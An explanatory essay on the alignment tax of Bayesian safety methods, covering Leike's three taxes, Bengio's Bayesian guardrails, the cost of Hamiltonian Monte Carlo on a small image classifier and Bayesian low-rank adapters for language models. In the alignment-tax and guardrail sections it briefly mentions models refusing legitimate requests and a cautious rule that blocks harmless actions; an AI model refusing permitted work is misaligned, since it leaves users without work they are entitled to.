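# The compute cost of Bayesian and uncertainty-aware safety methods, and whether AI labs will pay it

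## What the alignment tax is and what Bayesian methods promise

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Aligning a system can take money, computation and developers' time that an unaligned system wouldn't need, and it can reduce performance. AI researchers call this extra burden the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

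The size of the alignment tax is a particular problem for Bayesian safety methods, which rest on mathematical theorems. These methods assign probabilities to many competing explanations of the data and call for caution where the explanations disagree. Under stated assumptions, a theorem then limits the risk of harm. But for a large model, exact calculation over all the explanations takes far more computing power than anyone can supply, and approximations that need less may break the theorem's assumptions. Many of the safety measures in use today are heuristics, supported by tests and experience but not by a theorem. Whether AI companies will pay more for a method with a proof depends on how much more it costs and how much of the proof still applies once engineers have made the method affordable.

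### Three kinds of tax

The term "alignment tax" dates from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists no earlier use. Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, later described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is the expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

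Leike gave early figures for these. His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so its share of the total should shrink as models grow. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and fell to about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

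Researchers usually measure the performance tax in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as a model's score on a general set of evaluations before safety training minus its score afterwards. Points lost on a test are hard to compare with computing costs, but Leike proposed a way to convert them. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at inference to match the unaligned model's performance, the alignment tax is T%.

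Suppose a model recovers its lost performance by writing several answers and keeping the best one. If it writes k answers on a fraction f of its tasks and one answer on the rest, its total computation is f × k + (1 − f) times the original. The overhead, meaning the extra computation as a percentage of the original, is f × (k − 1). Writing two answers on every task gives an overhead of 100%. Writing four answers on a tenth of the tasks gives 0.1 × 3, or 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case because it counts all four answers as extra. A reader pointed out that the model would have written one of them anyway. Writing four answers on every task would give an overhead of 300%, so a developer who can confine the extra work to the risky tenth avoids nine-tenths of that overhead.

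The conversion assumes that more computation can restore the capability lost to alignment, which is doubtful when a model refuses a legitimate request and would refuse it again if asked a second time. It also leaves out the difficulty of implementing the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both implementation complexity and lost capability as part of the safety tax, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques that keep both low.

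### How much tax a developer can bear

Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between suppliers of language models. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the case is weak evidence. A lab can tolerate a much higher tax on an AI system it doesn't sell. If the computation for its automated safety research would be 1% of the cost of developing its next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

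Vivek Hebbar, in notes for a debate on the subject, sorted possible alignment taxes by size. An overhead below 0.001% is of no concern. Between 1% and a hundredfold, developers know how to build an aligned system, but the outcome depends on competition and incentives unless the leading group is far enough ahead to accept the overhead. If alignment multiplies the computation by anything from a hundred to 10²⁵, Hebbar counts the problem as unsolved. This last category matters for Bayesian methods because a procedure can be correct on paper and still require that much computation.

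The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the model to be helpful had made it a better product. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the large, unavoidable tax people once expected looks increasingly unlikely. This is persuasive for work that customers notice, but it is harder to see how a method that only lowers the probability of a rare disaster would recover its cost.

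Christiano distinguished two responses to a tax that remains positive. The first is to pay it. A company may be willing to bear the cost alone, and the EA Forum's entry on the subject adds that coordination can allow groups of developers to pay together, so that none falls behind by going first. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), placed much of AI policy work in this category. The second response is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving algorithms that are already easy to align until they can compete, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that companies already use. Research on Bayesian safety methods mostly tries to reduce the tax, starting from a procedure that has attractive guarantees but requires an infeasible amount of compute.

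### Bayes' rule and the model average

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The result, P(H | D), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, favours a prior that gives simple theories more weight and falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth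 of the weight.

In a hypothetical example of the rule, an AI agent proposes to run a maintenance script on a live server. The script has already run 20 times on test servers without doing damage. There are three hypotheses about the script.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 20 clean runs | Posterior | Chance of damage on the live server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script is harmless | 0.6 | 1 | 0.728 | 0 |
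| The script deletes customer records, which only live servers hold | 0.2 | 1 | 0.243 | 1 |
| The script damages any server one time in ten | 0.2 | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | 0.029 | 0.1 |

To predict what will happen on the live server, a Bayesian averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. With this Bayesian model average, the chance of damage is 0.728 × 0 + 0.243 × 1 + 0.029 × 0.1, or about 0.246.

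A system that relied on the single most probable hypothesis would put the chance at zero and approve the script. Standard neural network training carries a similar risk. It looks for one model that makes the training data as probable as possible, and in the example the first two hypotheses do that equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that this objective does not reward a learner for spreading its belief over both. More data of the same sort would not help. Another hundred clean runs on test servers would nearly eliminate the third hypothesis but leave the odds between the other two at three to one, with the estimated risk still at 25%. Bengio makes the general point in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even unlimited observations can fit several causal explanations if nobody has carried out the interventions that would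 distinguish them.

In a neural network, each setting of the parameters acts as a hypothesis. Settings that fit the training data well tend to agree on inputs like those in the data but may disagree on others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that averaging helps because each model may be overconfident, but in different predictions, so the average is less confident. According to *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), the average should be better calibrated than a single best-fit model, meaning that its probabilities should be closer to how often things actually happen. The benefit depends on the models disagreeing, so averaging does not correct a mistake they have all learned.

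Bayesian methods are useful for safety because they can warn of unfamiliar situations, where a confident error could do the most damage. A guardrail, a component that checks proposed actions and blocks those with too high an estimated risk, could use the average directly and refuse the script at a 25% chance of damage. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI* proposes a stricter rule, which rejects an action if any single plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the guardrail will block the action. However, the rule also blocks some harmless actions, and limiting this overcaution is an open problem.

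*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin et al., 2024) turned this reasoning into bounds on the probability of harm. The programme is attractive because a more powerful system could also be a safer one. More computation brings the estimated posterior closer to the true one, as Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) acknowledges that the true posterior can itself be mistaken if the data are too few, the prior is bad or the right hypothesis is missing from the set, and that available computation limits how closely a trained network can match it.

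### Exact, approximate and amortised inference

Applying Bayes' rule to three hypotheses takes a minute with a calculator. The calculation gets longer as hypotheses are added, because the rule sums over all of them. If an explanation involves 30 unstated yes-or-no facts, the sum has more than a billion terms, and each further fact doubles that number.

Exact inference means computing the posterior itself or drawing samples from it with a method that converges to it. The standard sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves randomly from one hypothesis to another under a rule which ensures that, in a long enough run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The run may have to be very long, because the process can stay in one group of good hypotheses and seldom cross to another. Sampling this way takes an enormous amount of compute even for a small image classifier.

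Approximate inference replaces the posterior with something similar that takes less compute. The Laplace method fits a bell-shaped curve around one good setting of the network's parameters. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with random parts switched off. An ensemble trains several networks separately and compares their answers. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) gives the usual formula, which approximates the average over all models with a plain average over M sampled ones. Running ten models of equal size instead of one adds 900% overhead, not counting the compute needed to obtain them. That explains why many people use the shortcut that takes the least compute and keep only the most probable hypothesis. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this shortcut no longer captures any uncertainty about which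 hypothesis is right.

An approximation that includes a false hypothesis predicting harm makes a guardrail too cautious, but the really serious danger, according to Bengio, is overlooking a true one. If an approximation missed the second hypothesis about the maintenance script, the estimated chance of damage would fall from 0.246 to 0.004, and nothing in the output would reveal the error. Drawing more samples from the same approximation would not reveal it either, because a hypothesis given almost no probability almost never appears in the samples. Bengio suggests deliberately searching outside the current set of hypotheses and making sure the set includes the theories humans have already written down.

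Amortised inference trains a neural network once to output approximate posterior answers, then uses it for every later query. This moves most of the computation into training. In Leike's terms, a performance tax on every use becomes largely a development tax, which a company can spread over many users. For this reason, Bengio's group has put its hopes in amortised inference. The answers remain approximate, though a system can refine them by using extra computation on difficult queries. When *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* appeared in 2025, researchers had tried these techniques only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading language models. Bengio also listed how to correct safely for the network's errors as an unsolved problem.

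A Bayesian method's low compute requirement therefore means little until we know what kind of inference the method performs. To judge any such method, we need to know what resources it requires, what guarantee remains with the resources people actually commit, and who has committed them and why. The same questions apply to non-Bayesian protections, and engineers and forecasters outside AI have had decades to answer them.

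## Computing a near-exact posterior for a small image classifier

A neural network's parameters, or weights, can take any numerical value, so its Bayesian model average is an integral instead of a sum. To predict the label y of a new image x after seeing data D, a Bayesian has to compute

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here w is one complete setting of the weights, p(y | x, w) is the probability of the label under that setting, and p(w | D) is the posterior. The integral has one dimension per weight, and for neural networks nobody can solve it with a formula. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying ten values of each weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network with only 100 weights.

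### Why no general shortcut exists

Theorists have studied this problem most closely in belief networks, diagrams in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the main results. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network can encode a logical formula so that computing one probability shows whether some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. A method that is fast for every belief network would therefore solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

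Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating the answer is hard. Always answering "one half" gives an error of at most 0.5, but according to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. Random sampling doesn't help either, unless a widely held conjecture about randomised algorithms is false.

These theorems concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that exact algorithms take less than exponential time on certain classes of network. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a fast approximate algorithm for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. It requires a moderate ratio between each variable's highest and lowest probability across all the states of the variables it depends on. Near-certain relationships make inference hard because they allow a network to encode logical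 formulas. This is a difficulty for a guardrail that reasons about software, where many causal relationships are close to certain.

The theorems rule out a method that is both fast and reliable for every model, but they don't show how much compute any particular model needs. Researchers had to measure that for a neural network.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the best-known measurement in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that simulates a particle sliding over a landscape. Each location is a setting of the weights, and more probable settings are lower. The height is −f(w), where f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), the log of likelihood times prior. HMC uses only slopes and differences in height, so it works without computing P(D), the sum over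 all hypotheses that makes Bayes' rule so compute-intensive.

To produce one sample, HMC goes through these steps:

1. Give the particle a push by drawing a random momentum m from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate its path in many short "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each step changes the momentum by half a step's worth of slope, moves the weights, and then changes the momentum by another half: m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w).
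3. Compare the particle's total energy, −f(w) + ½|m|², at the start and the end. A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so any change is numerical error.
4. Accept the new weights with probability min{1, exp(starting energy − final energy)}. Otherwise stay at the old weights and count them again.

The chain repeats this procedure thousands or millions of times in some applications. Users discard the early samples, known as burn-in, because they reflect the arbitrary starting point. HMC is exact in the sense that a long enough run converges to the true posterior, because the accept-or-reject step corrects the simulation's numerical error.

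The leapfrog steps use nearly all the compute. The slope ∇f(w) depends on every training example, so each step takes a full pass over the data. Ordinary training avoids this by updating the weights after each small batch, but in HMC the noise from small batches would shift the distribution away from the posterior. Larger steps don't help much either. When Izmailov and colleagues raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 22%.

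The path also has to be long, or each sample will closely resemble the one before. Izmailov and colleagues set its length to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. For a simple bell-shaped distribution, a path of this length produces a sample independent of the previous one. With their prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes (π/2 × √0.2) / 0.00001 ≈ 70,248 leapfrog steps.

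### 61 million passes over the data

The network was a version of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with roughly 270,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its task was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 training images, a number that divides evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. The whole computation took

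3 chains × 290 samples × 70,248 steps ≈ 61 million passes over the data.

Ordinary training of the same network took 500 passes, so the near-exact posterior needed about 122,000 times as much computation. Hebbar classes any overhead beyond a hundredfold as an unsolved problem. HMC also needed about 2,400 times as much computation as an ensemble of 50 ordinarily trained networks, which takes 25,000 passes. Each sample took around an hour, so even with all three chains running at once, the job would occupy the 512 chips for 12 days. Averaging over all 720 samples then means running 720 networks on every new image. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not propose HMC as a practical method.

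Even with this much compute, the posterior is only near-exact, because HMC is guaranteed to be exact only if it runs infinitely long. The chains agreed fairly well in their predictions. For 91% of the predicted probabilities, a standard test found little more variation across the chains than within each one, and one chain chose the same label as the other two combined on 94% of test images. However, some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out that the chains missed a region containing most of the probability.

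*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) shows this happening to another sampler on a problem with a known answer. A narrow spike held 90% of the posterior probability and a broad slab held the rest. Tempered sequential Monte Carlo, a popular method that gradually introduces the data's influence, missed the spike at every size tested, even with only ten dimensions. Its effective sample size, a common measure of sampling quality, still looked excellent. A safety case built on sampling would need some protection against failures that such measures don't detect.

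### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

Izmailov and colleagues tested the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with blur, noise and other corruptions applied at five intensities.

| Method | Passes over the data | Accuracy on clean images | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinarily trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
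| Variational inference, which fits a simple bell-shaped posterior | 800 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD, a sampler that uses small batches and has no accept-or-reject step | 10,000 per chain | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 20 million per chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On clean images, HMC had higher accuracy than the ensemble and higher likelihood, which measures how much probability a method gives to the correct labels. It also did better on a set of film reviews. But SGLD came within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about one two-thousandth of the computation.

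HMC performed worst of the methods compared on corrupted images. Its average was about the same as a single network's, and the single network did better at high corruption intensities. Samplers whose predictions were closer to HMC's also tended to be less robust than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods that do well on corrupted data may do so because they approximate the posterior poorly. This weakens the case that a better posterior makes a system safer.

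HMC was somewhat better than the ensemble at detecting images from a different dataset. The score is the probability that a method is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85. A heuristic designed only for this task scored 0.99.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that HMC does worse than ordinary training under heavy noise because its individual samples are weaker classifiers. Ordinary training optimizes the weights to fit the data as well as possible, while HMC draws from the much larger set of weights that fit reasonably well, so each sample is less accurate than an ordinarily trained network. Averaging the samples' predictions more than makes up for this on clean images, but under heavy noise the samples become too inaccurate for averaging to compensate.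 In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with strong noise, an ordinary network classified nearly 60% correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20%.

### When the prior is at fault

A poor prior can cause a similar failure even when the posterior is computed exactly. Suppose a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the likelihood, so their exact posterior is their prior. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks these unused weights towards zero, but exact sampling draws them at random from the prior. If noise then sets 100 such pixels to 1, a prior variance of 1/5 means that they add a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100/5), about 4.5, to each unit they feed into.

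It is unclear how much this contributed to the CIFAR-10-C result. Izmailov and colleagues changed the width of the prior in the digit experiment but could not close the gap. On clean data, the choice of prior made little difference to their results.

A poor prior is dangerous for a guardrail in a simpler way, because it can lead the guardrail to approve a harmful action. In the maintenance-script example, the hypothesis that the script deletes customer records had a prior of 0.2, and the estimated chance of damage was 25%. If that prior were 0.002 and the difference went to the harmless hypothesis, the exact calculation would put the chance of damage at about 0.5%. Roughly 0.2 percentage points of that would come from the record-deleting hypothesis and 0.3 from the third hypothesis, in which the script damages any server one time in ten. A guardrail with a 1% limit would approve the script,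 and more computation would not change that because the calculation is already exact.

### Tempering and the cold posterior dispute

The partial remedy that Izmailov and colleagues found is tempering, which raises the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) × p(w))^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. At T = 0.001, HMC became about as robust as ordinary training on the noisy digits. Izmailov and colleagues expected tempering to help on CIFAR-10-C as well, but did not test this.

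Tempering has a serious drawback for safety because it suppresses the disagreement that is supposed to trigger caution. In the script example, the harmless hypothesis is favored three to one over the record-deleting one. At T = 0.1, the odds become 3¹⁰ (59,049) to one, and the estimated chance of damage falls from 25% to less than 0.002%. A cold posterior is also no longer the posterior for the stated prior and likelihood, so theorems about the true posterior do not automatically apply to it.

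Researchers were already debating cold posteriors for a different reason. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks needed T below 1 to predict well even on clean data, and that at T = 1 they did worse than a single ordinary network. They suspected that the standard priors were inadequate. If they were right, computing an exact posterior with those priors would take a lot of compute and produce worse predictions than ordinary training.

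Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, such as mirror images. Using Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10, they found that lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. They argue that augmentation in effect supplies more data, which justifies a more concentrated posterior. On the film reviews, without augmentation, T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

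This is good evidence that the exact posterior is a sensible target on clean data, at least for these networks. But HMC loses some accuracy because it cannot use random data augmentation, which would make the likelihood random. A sampler that used much less compute reached 91.1% with augmentation and a cold posterior, higher than the 89.6% in the HMC comparison, although the two networks also normalised their internal signals differently.

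### Faster samplers since 2021

Sampling now takes far less compute, but the largest reductions come from giving up exactness. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduced MILE, which starts each chain from an ordinarily trained network instead of from random weights. A chain then makes 120,000 gradient evaluations, each a full pass over the data. That is about a ninth of what a self-tuning version of HMC needed in the paper's tests, and 170 times fewer than each of the 2021 chains made. On one protein dataset, training the starting networks took 12 minutes and MILE added 20, while the HMC-based method added 153.

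The largest network in the MILE experiments had 106,190 parameters, fewer than ResNet-20. MILE also omits the accept-or-reject step, which forces a sampler to take very small steps in networks with many weights to avoid constant rejections. MILE adjusts the step size to limit the numerical error, but some error remains.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, replaced full passes over the data with small batches. They applied their method, SMILE, to an 11.2-million-parameter ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 22-million-parameter image transformer and a small language model. For the ResNet, they ran eight chains of 15,000 steps, with 512 images per batch. At two gradient evaluations per step, this comes to roughly 2,500 passes over the data, plus training the eight starting networks. The 2021 experiment used about 25,000 times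 as many passes on a network one-fortieth the size. The best version of SMILE classified 91.4% of test images correctly, against 90.0% for an ordinary ensemble of eight.

However, SMILE does not sample from the true posterior. Its developers prove that uneven noise from small batches pulls the samples away from the posterior, and their correction is only approximate. On one ten-dimensional test problem, the correction reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.055, while the full-data version of the sampler had an error of 0.0001. SMILE also replaces the accept-or-reject step with a heuristic that discards any move with an unusually large energy error. Without this check, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Sommer and colleagues caution that good predictive scores do not necessarily mean a faithful posterior.

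In this recent work, samplers that keep the accept-or-reject step have been run only on much smaller networks. In September 2026, Yallup tested several samplers, including two with that step, on networks of 528 to 1,280 parameters. All gave similar predictions. Yallup also used two of the samplers and the Laplace method's bell-shaped approximation to estimate which of two network designs the data favoured. The two samplers gave the same answer as each other on all five datasets, but the Laplace method gave the opposite answer on two. On one of those two, the samplers favoured one design by a factor of about e³⁷, while the Laplace method favoured the other by about e¹⁶.

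## Cheap Bayesian approximations for large language models

Researchers have run the faster samplers mostly on networks with at most tens of millions of parameters. Language models have billions, and even a rough posterior over that many weights takes too much memory and compute. Recent work therefore mostly keeps the language model fixed and puts a posterior over a small set of added weights called a low-rank adapter.

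### A posterior over the adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Instead of adjusting every weight, LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with d inputs and n outputs, A has r rows and d columns, and B has n rows and r columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. If the layer has 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, W₀ has 12.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter has 57,344. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its original speed.

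The Bayesian version treats the adapter's weights as uncertain. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write the model average as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ

where Δ stands for A and B together and D is the fine-tuning data. This is the same integral as for the image classifier, except that it covers only the adapter's few million weights. It still has no exact formula, so the developer approximates p(Δ | D), draws N adapters from the approximation and averages the predictions of the N resulting models.

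### Four approximations

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and trains the model to find the member q that best matches the posterior. A method called BLoB gives each weight in A its own bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and treats the weights as independent. Each training step draws a random adapter from these curves and adjusts them to increase

E_q[log p(D | Δ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

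The first part rewards adapters that fit the data. The second penalizes moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalaBL, which puts the bell curves on only r numbers per layer, placed between A and B.

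The Laplace approximation starts from a trained adapter and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. The faster the fit worsens, the narrower the bell curve. Unlike BLoB, this method can capture relationships between weights, but the full table of curvatures for 3.8 million adapter weights would have about 14 trillion entries, so developers replace it with products of much smaller matrices.

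Dropout sampling switches off random parts of the adapter, both during training and in use. It adds no parameters.

A deep ensemble trains several adapters from different random seeds and averages their predictions. It assumes no particular shape for the posterior, but training time and storage grow with the number of adapters. Ordinary training does not produce weights in proportion to their posterior probability, so Samplawski and colleagues overstate the method when they describe it as sampling from the true posterior in principle.

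### What the methods cost

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the computing resources these methods need. They tested Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question. Their own method is variational, but it uses a more flexible distribution than independent bell curves. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

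| Method | Training time (LoRA = 1) | Inference cost (LoRA = 1) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 1 | 24.9 |
| Dropout, 4 samples | 4 | 4 | 23.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Laplace | 1.12 | 4.36 | 4.8 |
| BLoB (cost with 4 samples, calibration with 10) | 1.11 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 2.79 | 3.0 |

Bayesian-LoRA also needed 0.3% more memory in training. With two samples instead of four, it used 1.52 times as much compute at inference as ordinary LoRA.

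The 23% training overhead matters little because it applies only to fine-tuning. Typical runs in the Gym comparison took 5 to 20 minutes, so a 23% overhead would add between one and five minutes. The inference overhead of 52% to 179% recurs with every query and is far above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

A developer can reduce the overhead by using the average adapter for most queries, which adds no delay, and drawing samples only for risky ones. With four samples on a tenth of queries, the overhead would be about 18%. The system would need another way to identify risky queries, since it would not yet have computed the uncertainty.

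Inference overhead was higher in other measurements. In the Gym comparison, each sampling method used ten samples, and each sample took a pass through the whole language model, not just the adapter, so the overhead was about 900%. Samplawski and colleagues found all the sampling methods much slower than ordinary LoRA and none significantly faster than the rest. The Laplace method needs no repeated passes, but it was also slower than ordinary LoRA, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

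ScalaBL was the first of these methods to scale to a model with 32 billion parameters, about four times as large as those in earlier work. It needed 2,064 more parameters than ordinary LoRA, while BLoB needed about 5.3 million more. The Laplace method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte chip. However, ScalaBL's fewer parameters do not make sampling faster, and Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that its model average takes as long to compute as BLoB's.

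*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds random noise to the LoRA adapter, scaled to each input. The paper reports a training overhead of 29% in arithmetic operations over full fine-tuning, but this was measured on an image model and may not carry over to language models. On Llama-3-8B, with matched settings, BaLoRA raised accuracy on common-sense tests by an average of about 5% over ordinary LoRA. If that gain holds up, developers would have a reason to adopt the method even if they didn't care about uncertainty. The calibration gains were much smaller. On four image datasets, the change in calibration error ranged from a reduction of 0.13 percentage points to an increase of 0.01.

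### How much calibration improves

The large gains in the table look less impressive beside those from temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian. This method learns a single number from a validation set and uses it to make all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme. It needs only one pass per query. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it reduced the calibration error on the same Winogrande task from 24.9 to 6.3. On two sets of school science questions, it had lower calibration errors than Bayesian-LoRA (4.6 against 9.2, and 4.7 against 5.3).

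Samplawski and colleagues also found temperature scaling competitive on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested on a science question set common in earlier research. They suggest that a developer who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably use it instead of a Bayesian adapter. The Bayesian methods did better with few training examples, but their advantage disappeared as the training set grew. These findings are credible partly because the same group developed ScalaBL and had reason to hope the Bayesian methods would do better.

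Larger models also have less calibration error to correct. On the smallest Winogrande training set in the ScalaBL experiments, ordinary fine-tuning gave a calibration error of 20.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 12.9 with a 32-billion-parameter one. ScalaBL lowered these to 8.9 and 10.9. On the larger model, it also reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, in addition to requiring extra compute. Ensembles of three adapters often did best at this size, but they need three training runs.

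For safety, performance under distribution shift matters more. Lin and colleagues trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on harder questions about computing, engineering, law and health. Ordinary LoRA had calibration errors of 34 to 38, temperature scaling 16 to 23, and Bayesian-LoRA 11 to 20. Bayesian-LoRA beat temperature scaling in every subject except engineering, but its errors were still two to four times the 5.7 it had on familiar questions. A guardrail that has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk could not rely on probabilities this inaccurate.

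The Gym's results on noisy medical images are similar. Ordinary adapters still assigned high confidence to many of their wrong answers, while most Bayesian ones appropriately became less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next.

### What the adapter posterior leaves out

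An adapter posterior covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter ScalaBL experiment, the adapter had 3.8 million weights, about 0.05% of the total. The method assigns no uncertainty to the other 99.95%, including any errors they carry from the original training. If that training taught the model that maintenance scripts never delete records, every sampled adapter would start from the same mistake. The adapter's rank also limits how the samples can differ. When B is fixed and A is random, as in BLoB, a rank-8 adapter can vary a layer's response to a given input in at most eight directions out of thousands.

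The approximations also assume the posterior's shape, usually a single bell curve around one solution. Training-Free Bayesianization, a recent method, adds increasing noise to a finished adapter until performance on a reference dataset falls by a chosen tolerance. The resulting spread therefore depends on how much performance the developer will give up, not directly on how strongly the data support each hypothesis.

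In variational inference, the distance from the true posterior is unknown even when training succeeds. Writing ELBO (short for evidence lower bound) for the quantity that training increases,

log P(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

Since P(D) is fixed, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. But nobody can compute P(D) for a large model, so the remaining distance is unknown. BLoB and ScalaBL multiply the penalty for moving q away from the prior by an adjustable weight. Unless that weight matches the one Bayes' rule implies, they approximate a tempered version of the posterior.

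Even when the remaining distance is small, q can omit an important hypothesis. If q misses the record-deleting hypothesis in the maintenance-script example and keeps the other two in their correct proportions, the KL divergence is only log(1/0.757), or about 0.28, even though the estimated risk falls almost to zero. This form of the divergence heavily penalises q for including hypotheses that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for omitting hypotheses that the posterior supports.

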